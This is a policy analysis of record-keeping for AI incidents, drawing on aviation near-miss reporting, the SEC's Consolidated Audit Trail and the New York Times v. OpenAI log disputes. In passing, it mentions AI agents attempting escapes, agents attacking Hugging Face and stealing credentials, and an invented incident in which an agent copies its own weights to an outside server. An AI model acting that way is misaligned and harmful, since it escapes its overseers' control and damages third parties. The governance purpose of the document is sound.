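NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* identifies the route and the FAA's failure to review it as central to the probable cause, and lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" as a contributing factor. The board recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and that the FAA notify everyone involved in a near collision while the relevant data still exist. Such notification would also suit AI developers, since Services Australia and the Philadelphia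 police learned of their incidents only when a developer told them.

On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although enough staff were available to split the work. Until 2023, supervisors had to log when they combined the two jobs and why. The NTSB concluded that dropping this requirement made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. Similarly, requiring whoever approves a release at an AI developer to write down their reasons may make them think harder about the decision, even if no auditor ever reads them.

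### Which conditions carry over to AI

Wei and Heim, who completed their study of nine industries' reporting systems at RAND, attribute ASRS's success to several conditions: NASA cannot punish anyone who reports, reports are de-identified, the FAA promises not to use most of them in enforcement, and the industry helped design the system from early on. AI developers and governments could copy all of these conditions.

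The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar system for railroads and also chose NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral custodian therefore also has to give members something useful, as ASIAS does with its benchmarks.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. They point to competition between developers and to the wide range of industries in which AI can cause harm. The FAA runs some staff reporting programmes with labour unions, and unions barely exist at AI companies. A close partnership could also give the companies too much influence over their regulator.

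Enforcement is also more divided for frontier AI developers. Much of the protection for airlines comes from a promise by one regulator, the FAA, whereas a frontier developer would need similar promises from several authorities.

The small number of frontier developers makes anonymity difficult. Suppose three developers publish a simple average of 20 blocked escape attempts per 10,000 agent runs. A developer with a rate of 8 can work out that its two rivals' rates add up to 52. If one rival has already published a rate of 12, the other's must be 40. This is much harder with 45 airlines. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so a custodian might have to publish warnings without averages.

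Small groups can still share data. MITRE has used the ASIAS model with three children's hospitals, and with carmakers that pooled data on automatic emergency braking. The carmakers are the closer comparison to AI developers because they compete and have designs to protect. But unlike crash data, which describe what happened on the road, an agent's trajectory may also show how its model reasons.

AI developers also have no common equivalent of flight data. Altitude means the same thing at every airline, but what one developer logs as a single "tool call" may be several entries in another's log. The Washington case shows that even precise measurements are hard to use without an agreed threshold. A pool could start with one narrow event, such as a control blocking an agent's request for a website outside its permitted list. Each developer would also need to report how many runs had internet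 access. Otherwise a company that ran more tests, or kept better logs, would look more dangerous.

The speed at which AI models are replaced is a harder problem. Four years passed between Denver's height separation and its angled approach. At the rate cited earlier from Gomez and colleagues, one major model release every 110 days, a developer would release 14 models in that time. PSA reviewed collision alerts after a delay of several months, and even that delay could leave an AI developer studying a model it had already replaced. Pooled findings would stay useful longer if they concerned monitoring software, access controls or outside testing companies, which may serve several generations of models.

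Pooling data could also help most with shared services. One developer can already run more than 100,000 tests of its own models, so it may not need competitors' data to study a common failure. But it is less likely to notice when a fault at a testing company also affects its competitors. Denver's runways posed a similar problem because many airlines used them and none could redesign the flight approach alone.

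Building trust may take longer than building the software. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that ASIAS recruiters credited business aviation operators' willingness to join to groundwork on pooling flight data about 15 years earlier. AI developers would need similar trust, but the material they shared would be more revealing. Model trajectories can give away trade secrets, whereas flight data show how a crew flew an aircraft, not how to build a better one.

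Developers could keep the trajectories on their own computers, run the custodian's queries there, and send back only counts and short descriptions of faults. This would protect trade secrets better than a central store, but the custodian would have to trust that each developer had searched all its logs. To check, the custodian could send analysts to rerun some queries on the developer's premises, much as OpenAI let outside investigators examine trajectories on site after the Hugging Face attack.

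## The Consolidated Audit Trail in US securities markets

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US stock exchanges and brokers to send a record of every order in US shares and listed options to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It is the closest working precedent for requiring competing firms to report to a single audit trail. Regulators rely on it, but it took 12 years to complete, and building it cost nearly eight times the SEC's highest estimate. In 2025 a court struck down the SEC's formula for sharing the cost.

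### From the flash crash to one database

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in market value, and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the futures regulator published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

The evidence was scattered across several sources. Regulators could ask brokers for trading records known as "blue sheets", but these listed only completed trades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that supervises brokers, ran one audit trail for shares, and a group of options exchanges ran another for options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which opened a review of the whole system, describes joining such sources as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Some records had no common field that could be used to match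 them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes a single trail, 20 days after the crash |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts Rule 613, which orders the exchanges and FINRA to design the trail together |
| 2015 | The exchanges and FINRA file their plan |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves it |
| 2020 | The CAT starts operating, and brokers begin to join in five phases |
| September 2021 | FINRA retires its older trail for shares |
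| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the CAT is complete |

Rule 613 required even the smallest brokers to start reporting within three years of the plan's approval, a deadline that would have fallen in November 2019. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* included financial milestones meant to speed up the work. If the exchanges and FINRA finished late, they could recover less of the cost from brokers.

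### What firms report

Exchanges and brokers report each time they create, receive, change, cancel or carry out an order. When one firm sends an order to another, both report the transfer.

Cancelled orders are important evidence of spoofing, a form of manipulation in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders they don't intend to complete. Blue sheets would miss these orders, much as a log of completed actions misses an AI agent's rejected tool calls.

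Each firm uses its own order numbers. The database links them in a "daisy chain" (the plan's term) and assigns one number to the whole series. Firms therefore don't need a common numbering system, as long as each passes on a reference that the next firm can cite.

### One order through the system

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A sends the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges. The table uses simplified, invented references.

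| Recorded time | Reporter | Event | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order | A-17 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A-17, sent as R-5 |
| 10:00:00.010 | Broker B | Receives it | R-5, now B-204 |
| 10:00:00.150 | Broker B | Sends 600 shares to Exchange X and 400 to Exchange Y | B-204, sent as R-8 and R-9 |
| 10:00:00.160 | Exchange X | Receives its part and buys 600 shares | R-8, now X-61 |
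| 10:00:00.165 | Exchange Y | Receives its part but finds no seller | R-9, now Y-33 |
| 10:00:05.000 | Broker B | Cancels the remaining 400 | R-9 |

The SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day. Clocks within these limits could still record events in the wrong order. If Broker A's clock ran 10 milliseconds fast, Broker B's ran 5 slow and an order took 5 to travel from A to B, the records would show B receiving the order 10 milliseconds before A sent it.

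Two clocks can each be within 50 milliseconds of the standard and still be 100 milliseconds apart. Here the sequence is clear from the reference R-5, because Broker B can't receive an order before Broker A sends it. If the recorded times of two unrelated orders at different brokers were less than 100 milliseconds apart, those times alone could not show which order came first.

The records then go through a fixed timetable, counted from the day of the trade:

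| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Firms report the events |
| Day 1, noon | The operator completes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected, linked data |

If Broker B mistakenly reported R-6 instead of R-5, the database would fail to match Broker A's record of sending the order with Broker B's record of receiving it. Broker B would have until the third morning to correct the reference. By the sixth, a regulator could trace the purchase on Exchange X back to Broker A's customer account. After another flash crash, investigators could get linked records within about a week, though they would still need time to explain what had happened.

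### Who runs it and who may search it

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT in equal shares through CAT LLC. A FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, operates it. Authorised staff at the SEC, FINRA and each exchange may search the data, but only for regulatory work. Nasdaq's regulatory staff can therefore examine orders sent to the New York Stock Exchange, a competitor, whereas members of the airlines' pool cannot open one another's records.

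Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even if it shares a parent company with others. FINRA complained in 2025 that four corporate groups held 21 of the 27 votes. That is more than the 18 needed for the two-thirds majority that some decisions require. Brokers have only an advisory committee, although they supply much of the data and pay much of the cost. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law does not allow the SEC to give outsiders a vote on such committees.

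### The cost

| | 2016 estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Building the CAT | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022, before it was complete |
| Running it for a year | About $56 million | Nearly $200 million in 2023; $156 million budgeted for 2026 |
| Records in a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Records in a trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |

Volume explains much of the overrun in running costs, as an SEC (2026) fact sheet also concludes. The median number of options quotes in a day rose almost 28-fold between January 2017 and March 2025. The running cost per million records fell from about $3.80 in the 2016 figures to about $1 in the 2026 budget, at 2024 volumes. Computing also became cheaper in those years, so the fall doesn't prove that the CAT was well managed, and it doesn't explain the cost of building it. But anyone who budgets for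 an audit trail should consider the volume forecast as carefully as the price of storage.

The audit trail's first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The SEC and the exchanges have since cut costs by relaxing deadlines, moving older data to cheaper storage and keeping less of it. CAT LLC may now delete any data after three years. It may delete quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options, after six months.

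### The fight over who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the audit trail's cost into thirds, between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. It also let the exchanges and FINRA seek to pass their third on to brokers. If only FINRA did so, brokers would bear 77% of the cost, and if all of them did, brokers would bear 100%.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, ruled for them in July 2025. Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, gave two main reasons for striking down the order:

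- The SEC had always said that both sides must pay, and it had not explained why one side could now escape. The exchanges would have little reason to control a budget that they set but didn't have to pay.
- The SEC had relied on its 2016 analysis of costs and benefits, although the real costs had turned out to be several times higher.

The SEC had replied that the exchanges would watch costs because they would pay a third of them, but Brasher pointed out that the order let them avoid paying that third.

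The court delayed the effect of its ruling to give the SEC time to respond, and CAT LLC told firms in *CAT Alert 2025 03* (2025) that billing would continue in the meantime. The exchanges later funded the CAT with reserves collected under the order the court had struck down. Citadel objected, but the SEC maintained that the ruling did not forbid this use of the reserves.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding formula with the same three shares. It bars the exchanges and FINRA from charging their members a new fee that directly passes on their own third, though they may still recover the money through other fees. Brokers' payments end after March 2028, so the formula is temporary. The American Securities Association challenged it in court within days.

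### Privacy, security and legal authority

The original plan required the CAT to hold customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The American Securities Association argued that collecting this information violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* called the CAT "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector". Critics also worried that a single data breach could expose the information of a huge number of investors.

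The SEC gradually accepted much of this argument. It waived the three items above in 2020. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual US investors, because thieves could use them to impersonate customers and get into their accounts, according to the SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025). In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the exchanges delete the details the CAT already held.

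Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code and sends only the code to an isolated part of the CAT, which converts it into a customer ID that is the same at every broker. A regulator who needs a name must ask the broker for it, and a blue-sheet request normally takes up to 10 business days. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may receive several IDs if they give different identity documents to different brokers.

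Removing names has made the database much less useful to an identity thief, but a successful attacker could still learn how large investors trade. Regulators also still need the blue sheets, which many people expected the CAT to replace, because the database no longer contains names. The exchanges have raised the possibility of abolishing customer IDs as well to save money. Industry representatives warned that regulators would then send brokers more requests for information.

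The dispute over the SEC's legal authority to create the CAT is unresolved. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that Congress never authorised it (*In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order*, 2025). The SEC relies on two sections of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, one on recordkeeping and one on the national market system. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the funding order without deciding whether the CAT itself was lawful. A class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority directly, but in February 2026 the judge agreed to keep it on hold until July. In the second funding case, a brief published by the Office of Senator Cotton (2026) adds an argument based on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which gives Congress control over federal spending.

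### The SEC's plan to take control

By 2026 the main question was who should run the CAT. "Project 2025", a conservative policy plan to which SEC chairman Paul Atkins had contributed, called for abolishing it. But the exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback", according to Corso (2026), *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*. FINRA (2026) also defended the need for a consolidated trail. The CAT had proved its value in enforcement. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC has cited its data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which someone trades ahead of a large order they know is coming.

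Brokers wanted the SEC to take over the CAT. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, blames the overruns on flawed governance and "insular decision making" and asks the SEC to pay for the CAT from its own budget. At least one small investor wanted a stronger CAT and asked the SEC for live reporting and for the names of firms that make errors (Morton, 2026).

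On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to replace Rule 613. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data to the SEC or an operator it chose, and Congress would fund the system. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the exchanges would no longer own the system but would keep their access to the data. Each reporting firm would have to write a policy for correcting errors and review it every year, instead of meeting fixed error thresholds.

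The public would still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA. They usually pass these fees on to brokers, who charge their customers. However, the SEC, which decides what data to collect, would have to justify the cost to Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

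### What AI developers could copy

The daisy chain is probably the most useful feature for AI developers. Work on a frontier model passes between companies, such as the developer, an outside tester and a cloud provider. If each company recorded the hand-off and passed on a reference, a custodian could join their records without requiring a shared numbering system. After the break-ins that began in Irregular's test environments, investigators could have followed such a chain from each developer's records to the same vendor.

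If both sides reported each hand-off, their records would also reveal events that one side never logged, which a hash chain can't do. For example, a developer might record sending a model to a tester that has no record of receiving it. An event would stay hidden only if both companies left it out.

Passing on a reference works much less well for an agent that has escaped its controls. A broker does it because it wants the next firm to carry out the order, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to pass on a reference that identified them as OpenAI's.

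Developers could also copy the CAT's customer codes to notice when someone banned by one company opens an account with another. This would be harder than in securities markets, because people can sign up for many AI services with an email address, which they can easily change. The CAT's timetable for corrections would be easier to copy. Regulators get raw CAT data quickly and firms must then correct it, whereas New York and Illinois will leave such updates optional.

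### Where the comparison breaks down

Share trades are as standardised as flight data, but firms still report them to the CAT in a range of formats, which the operator has to convert. The exchanges also disagreed with the SEC about whether firms must report offers that traders shout on exchange floors. Some cost estimates included a full-time employee for each floor participant to report them. The SEC has exempted these offers from reporting until July 2030. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be spoken advice to let a test continue, which could matter more to an investigator than thousands of logged events.

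Risk judgements are even harder to check. The CAT can detect many errors because two firms report the same hand-off, but when a developer rates a risk as "moderate", no other company has a matching record. Software could check that the rating cites a real test and that the test came before the release, but a person would have to judge whether the rating was reasonable.

Trajectories would also be far more expensive to analyse. The CAT's budget comes to about a dollar per million events, while Wijk and colleagues used roughly $300 of computing credits per trajectory to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A shared trail for AI would therefore have to collect short, standard entries for events such as tests, releases and blocked requests, and leave the trajectories with the developers.

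The SEC also had advantages that no US authority has over frontier developers. Brokers and exchanges already had to keep records and show them to the SEC, and the exchanges had a legal duty to supervise their members. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum have no legal duty to supervise each other, so they would have a weaker claim to search each other's records. If they owned the custodian, they could also keep its scope narrow to save money or avoid embarrassment.

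A law creating a similar audit trail for AI developers could settle who owns it, what it may collect and who pays for it before anyone starts building. When the SEC approved the CAT in 2016, it left open how much the exchanges and the brokers would each contribute, and ten years later they were still in court over the split.

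## The ChatGPT log dispute: retention, privacy and use in court

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the articles for users. The Times and other news publishers that joined the case wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what people typed and what ChatGPT answered, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. But OpenAI had committed to letting users decide whether it kept their conversations.

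### The order to keep deleted conversations

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. A company that faces or expects a lawsuit must therefore stop routine deletion of relevant records, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked instead whether OpenAI could set aside the conversations that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to have these conversations deleted and that privacy laws in many countries gave them the right to do so. It also said it had no technology for keeping only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work.

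Four months later, OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the data aside without an order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. Three days later, in a second *Order*, Wang refused to reconsider.

In a formal objection in June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If users did this, the remaining logs would understate the copying. Anyone investigating a crime planned with a chatbot would have the same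 problem, because users who planned crimes have more reason than others to delete their conversations.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended by agreement between the two sides on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. Their agreement, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), gives no reason. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named.

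### The sample of 20 million conversations

OpenAI says the publishers demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI would de-identify the sample by removing names and other details that point to a particular person. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from the Enterprise version for businesses.

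OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It proposed to search the conversations for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles, and to produce only the relevant conversations. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) warned that de-identification would not remove private information that identifies nobody directly, such as confidential source code or medical details. It also cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the outputs were relevant. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations.

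The publishers had since suggested that 14–24% of conversations might be relevant, because that is the share in which people look for information. In a letter to Wang, they called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). OpenAI replied that the Times had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own logs because they contained private information.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and the proposed search. Stein reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than the people in an earlier wiretap case, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case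 requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

OpenAI had delivered the sample on 15 December, while its appeal was pending, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that she called it "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions. OpenAI supplied a new version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that the new version still hides some of their own names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search.

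### Accusations of deletion

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. She also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company told the court it would have to build a new system to search its logs, although it had already built search tools and had compiled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. They also allege that it compressed tens of billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting others after the May 2025 order. By their account, OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations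 in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together these make up roughly 9% of the sample, though the publishers put the figure at 10% in their motion.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The company had told the publishers in May that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations for over a year. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses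 the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of their work was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Much of this argument is about which datasets OpenAI had, which it could search, and what it deleted and when. A central index of the kind described earlier, with a dated entry for each dataset and deletion, could have answered many of these questions in days. It would also have weakened any claim that a search was too difficult, which a developer might see as a reason not to build an index. But a company that can reliably find the relevant conversations has a better chance of persuading a judge to leave other users' conversations alone.

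### Privacy law and retention

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask a company to erase their data. There are exceptions, including one for legal claims, but an American court order is not in itself a legal obligation under EU law. An American judge could therefore order a developer with users in both places to keep data that a European regulator expects it to delete.

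OpenAI's agreement with the publishers reduced this conflict by leaving European data out of the long-term store. The exclusion would hinder an investigation into an incident that began with a request from a user in Paris, because the conversation might have been deleted while an identical one from Chicago was kept.

The conflict is much smaller for the agent incidents of 2026, which mostly happened during training or testing. Test trajectories contain few customer conversations, so a developer could keep them for a year while deleting ordinary chats after a month. It would still have to check them for personal data an agent had picked up elsewhere, such as the credentials stolen from Hugging Face.

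Ordinary chats matter more when the user later commits a crime. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for violating its rules on violent content. It did not tell the police because it saw no "imminent and credible" risk. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations are now central evidence about whether OpenAI should have done more, and a strict early-deletion policy could have destroyed them.

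### Stored records as evidence for opponents

British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI asked the court to seal the ChatGPT conversations, citing a Canadian police investigation, privacy in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. She allowed the parties to hide only one person's name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The rest is due to become public on 8 December.

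Employees' internal documents can be as damaging as users' chats. In the copyright case, the Times has quoted a January 2023 memo in which a Microsoft director called AI companies' use of other people's work "the largest theft of labor in human history". It has also quoted the head of ChatGPT describing the product as an "existential threat" to publishers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote a frank entry in a risk register just as easily, and could use consolidated records to trace that entry to the person who approved the release despite it.

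Developers could respond by keeping fewer records, but that is also risky. If a company loses electronic records that it had a duty to preserve, a US court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable. However, these penalties apply only once the duty to preserve exists, so they do little to stop a company from choosing short retention periods before then, or from discussing its worst risks only in meetings without minutes.

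### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get or give legal advice. A related rule in US law protects much of what lawyers and their clients prepare for an expected lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she switched off a monitor, the conversation may be privileged, but the publishers' or victims' lawyers can still ask her under oath whether she switched it off.

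National Law Review points out that the US agencies' October practices do not cover privilege, even though they call for after-action reports and for sharing timelines and transcripts with affected organisations. Giving a privileged document to an outsider can waive the privilege, so a cautious lawyer may keep the most candid findings inside the legal department. In the invented INC-52, the owner of RISK-9 might then learn that the list of permitted websites had changed but not why the company's review process had missed the change, and the next person to approve a release could repeat the mistake.

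A company can also lose privilege over its lawyers' messages about deleting data. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books that authors allege were pirated, and the authors wanted to know why. Wang ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, according to Law360. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein upholds disovery of 20M ChatGPT chat logs of users* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had waived its privilege, and that OpenAI's objection was still before Stein in early January 2026. The site's author thought this was a bigger issue than the 20 million logs. If the reason for a deletion exists only in lawyers' messages, a company has to choose between explaining the deletion and keeping those messages privileged.

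The simplest remedy is to write two documents. Engineers would produce a factual incident report for the shared trail, with the times, versions and failed safeguards. Lawyers would separately advise on liability. The company would have to accept that its opponents may get the engineers' report. But it might have to hand that report over anyway, since US courts can treat a report as an ordinary business record if the company would have written it regardless of any lawsuit.

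### Do safe harbours buy candour?

A safe harbour encourages a company to share information, unlike privilege, which lets it withhold documents. Under a safe harbour, the law bars or limits the use of a good-faith report against the reporter by an authority, and sometimes by a court. GovAI wants policymakers to try safe harbours for AI incidents.

The argument is that people won't report their mistakes if they expect punishment. Aviation's reporting systems support this to some extent, but the railroads' low participation in a similar system suggests that protection alone is not enough. The Microsoft and OpenAI staff quoted in the copyright case also wrote candidly without special protection, though they may not have expected the Times' lawyers to read what they wrote.

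The objection to a safe harbour is that it can shield negligence. Suppose a law protected everything a developer told the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge account, including its decision in June 2025 not to call the police. The company could report that decision after the attack and then argue that the victims' families could not use it in court. Hoefer expects incident records to help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones, but courts would need access to the records to do this.

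Protecting the report but not the facts in it would meet much of this objection. In the invented INC-60, where an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the line might fall as follows:

| Record | Could a plaintiff use it? |
|---|---|
| January test result T-310 | Yes |
| Decision DEC-40 and its reasons | Yes |
| The agent's trajectory and the network logs | Yes |
| The company's report to the authorities | No |
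| Opinions in the later review about what staff should have done | No |

The three available records existed before the company reported anything, and sending copies to an authority would not change their status. This design works only if the company keeps the originals, because a plaintiff who can't read the report needs them. A company that fails to preserve them should therefore lose the protection.

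Protecting only the report would leave DEC-40, the record most likely to lose the company a lawsuit, exposed. It would make people more candid after an incident but would do little for the person writing down reasons before a release. That weakness seems acceptable, because protecting the decision as well would protect the negligence itself.

Legislators could also limit the protection to companies that report within 72 hours, and withdraw it for deliberate violations or false statements. They could shield companies from fines but still let victims sue. That would be easier to defend politically, but a developer that worries mainly about private lawsuits might not become much more candid. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims, far more than the maximum state fine for a single breach of an AI safety law.

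### Sampling, separate keys and shorter retention

A developer can also reduce the conflict by changing what it stores. Each method costs an investigator something.

A developer can use a random sample of conversations to estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice, but sampling is a poor way to preserve the history of one incident because it usually misses rare events. If the developer keeps a random 1 in every 1,000 conversations and a fault affects 5,000, the sample will contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains at least one is over 99%. If the fault affects 20, the chance falls to 2%. For a single event like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it is 0.1%. Replacing lost conversations can also distort the sample. The publishers allege that OpenAI's replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

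Removing identities protects users from casual readers and makes sharing easier. But it may leave sensitive details in place, as OpenAI warned, and removing more of those details can destroy evidence. If a redaction tool had hidden web addresses in the INC-52 trajectory, nobody could have seen that the agent used the package site. Removing identities also takes time. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, which is too slow for an investigator trying to stop an attack.

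Separate keys are a better fit for incident records because they hide the information without destroying it. One arrangement would work like this:

1. Software replaces each account name with a code and keeps the list of codes in a separate system.
2. It encrypts the conversations, using a different key for each account.
3. A custodian outside the engineering team holds the keys.
4. When an incident occurs, an investigator cites its number and asks for the keys to the affected accounts only.
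5. If a user deletes their data and no hold applies, the custodian destroys the key, which makes every stored copy unreadable.

An investigator has to wait for approval and can't search freely through encrypted text for similar cases. Once the custodian destroys a key, the evidence is as lost as if the company had deleted it. Separate keys mainly protect against thieves and curious employees. They offer little protection in court, since a judge can order a company to use any key it controls.

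Keeping logs only briefly by default, with a hold after an incident, protects privacy best because the company never accumulates years of conversations. OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that it keeps even data marked for deletion for 30 days. That gives investigators some time, but a hold can't preserve logs that have already been deleted, and the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents went unnoticed for more than 30 days. Agent tests therefore need a longer default retention period than consumer chats.

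The hold also has to be narrow and ready to use. Wang asked in January 2025 for a way to separate the data in dispute, and waited four months without getting a commitment before ordering OpenAI to keep everything. A developer that can preserve the logs of one deployment within minutes can offer a judge, or its own investigators, a less drastic option than keeping every user's deleted conversations.

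## Internal and outside auditors: access to confidential records

Separate keys and short retention periods limit who can read a developer's records, but someone independent still has to read them to check whether the developer kept its promises. An auditor can do this at the developer's offices and publish a conclusion without removing the records. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

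### What an Illinois auditor will examine

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to Section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident to the state. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, and the company must follow its framework, so the auditor still has a reason to examine the incident records.

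Suppose INC-60, the invented escape of a model's weights, happened in April 2028 instead of 2027. The incident rules would not require the company to tell any authority who approved internal use of the model in DEC-40, or why. The auditor could ask to see that decision, because the framework has to cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively internally.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require confidentiality and on-site review, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a test report with months of software changes.

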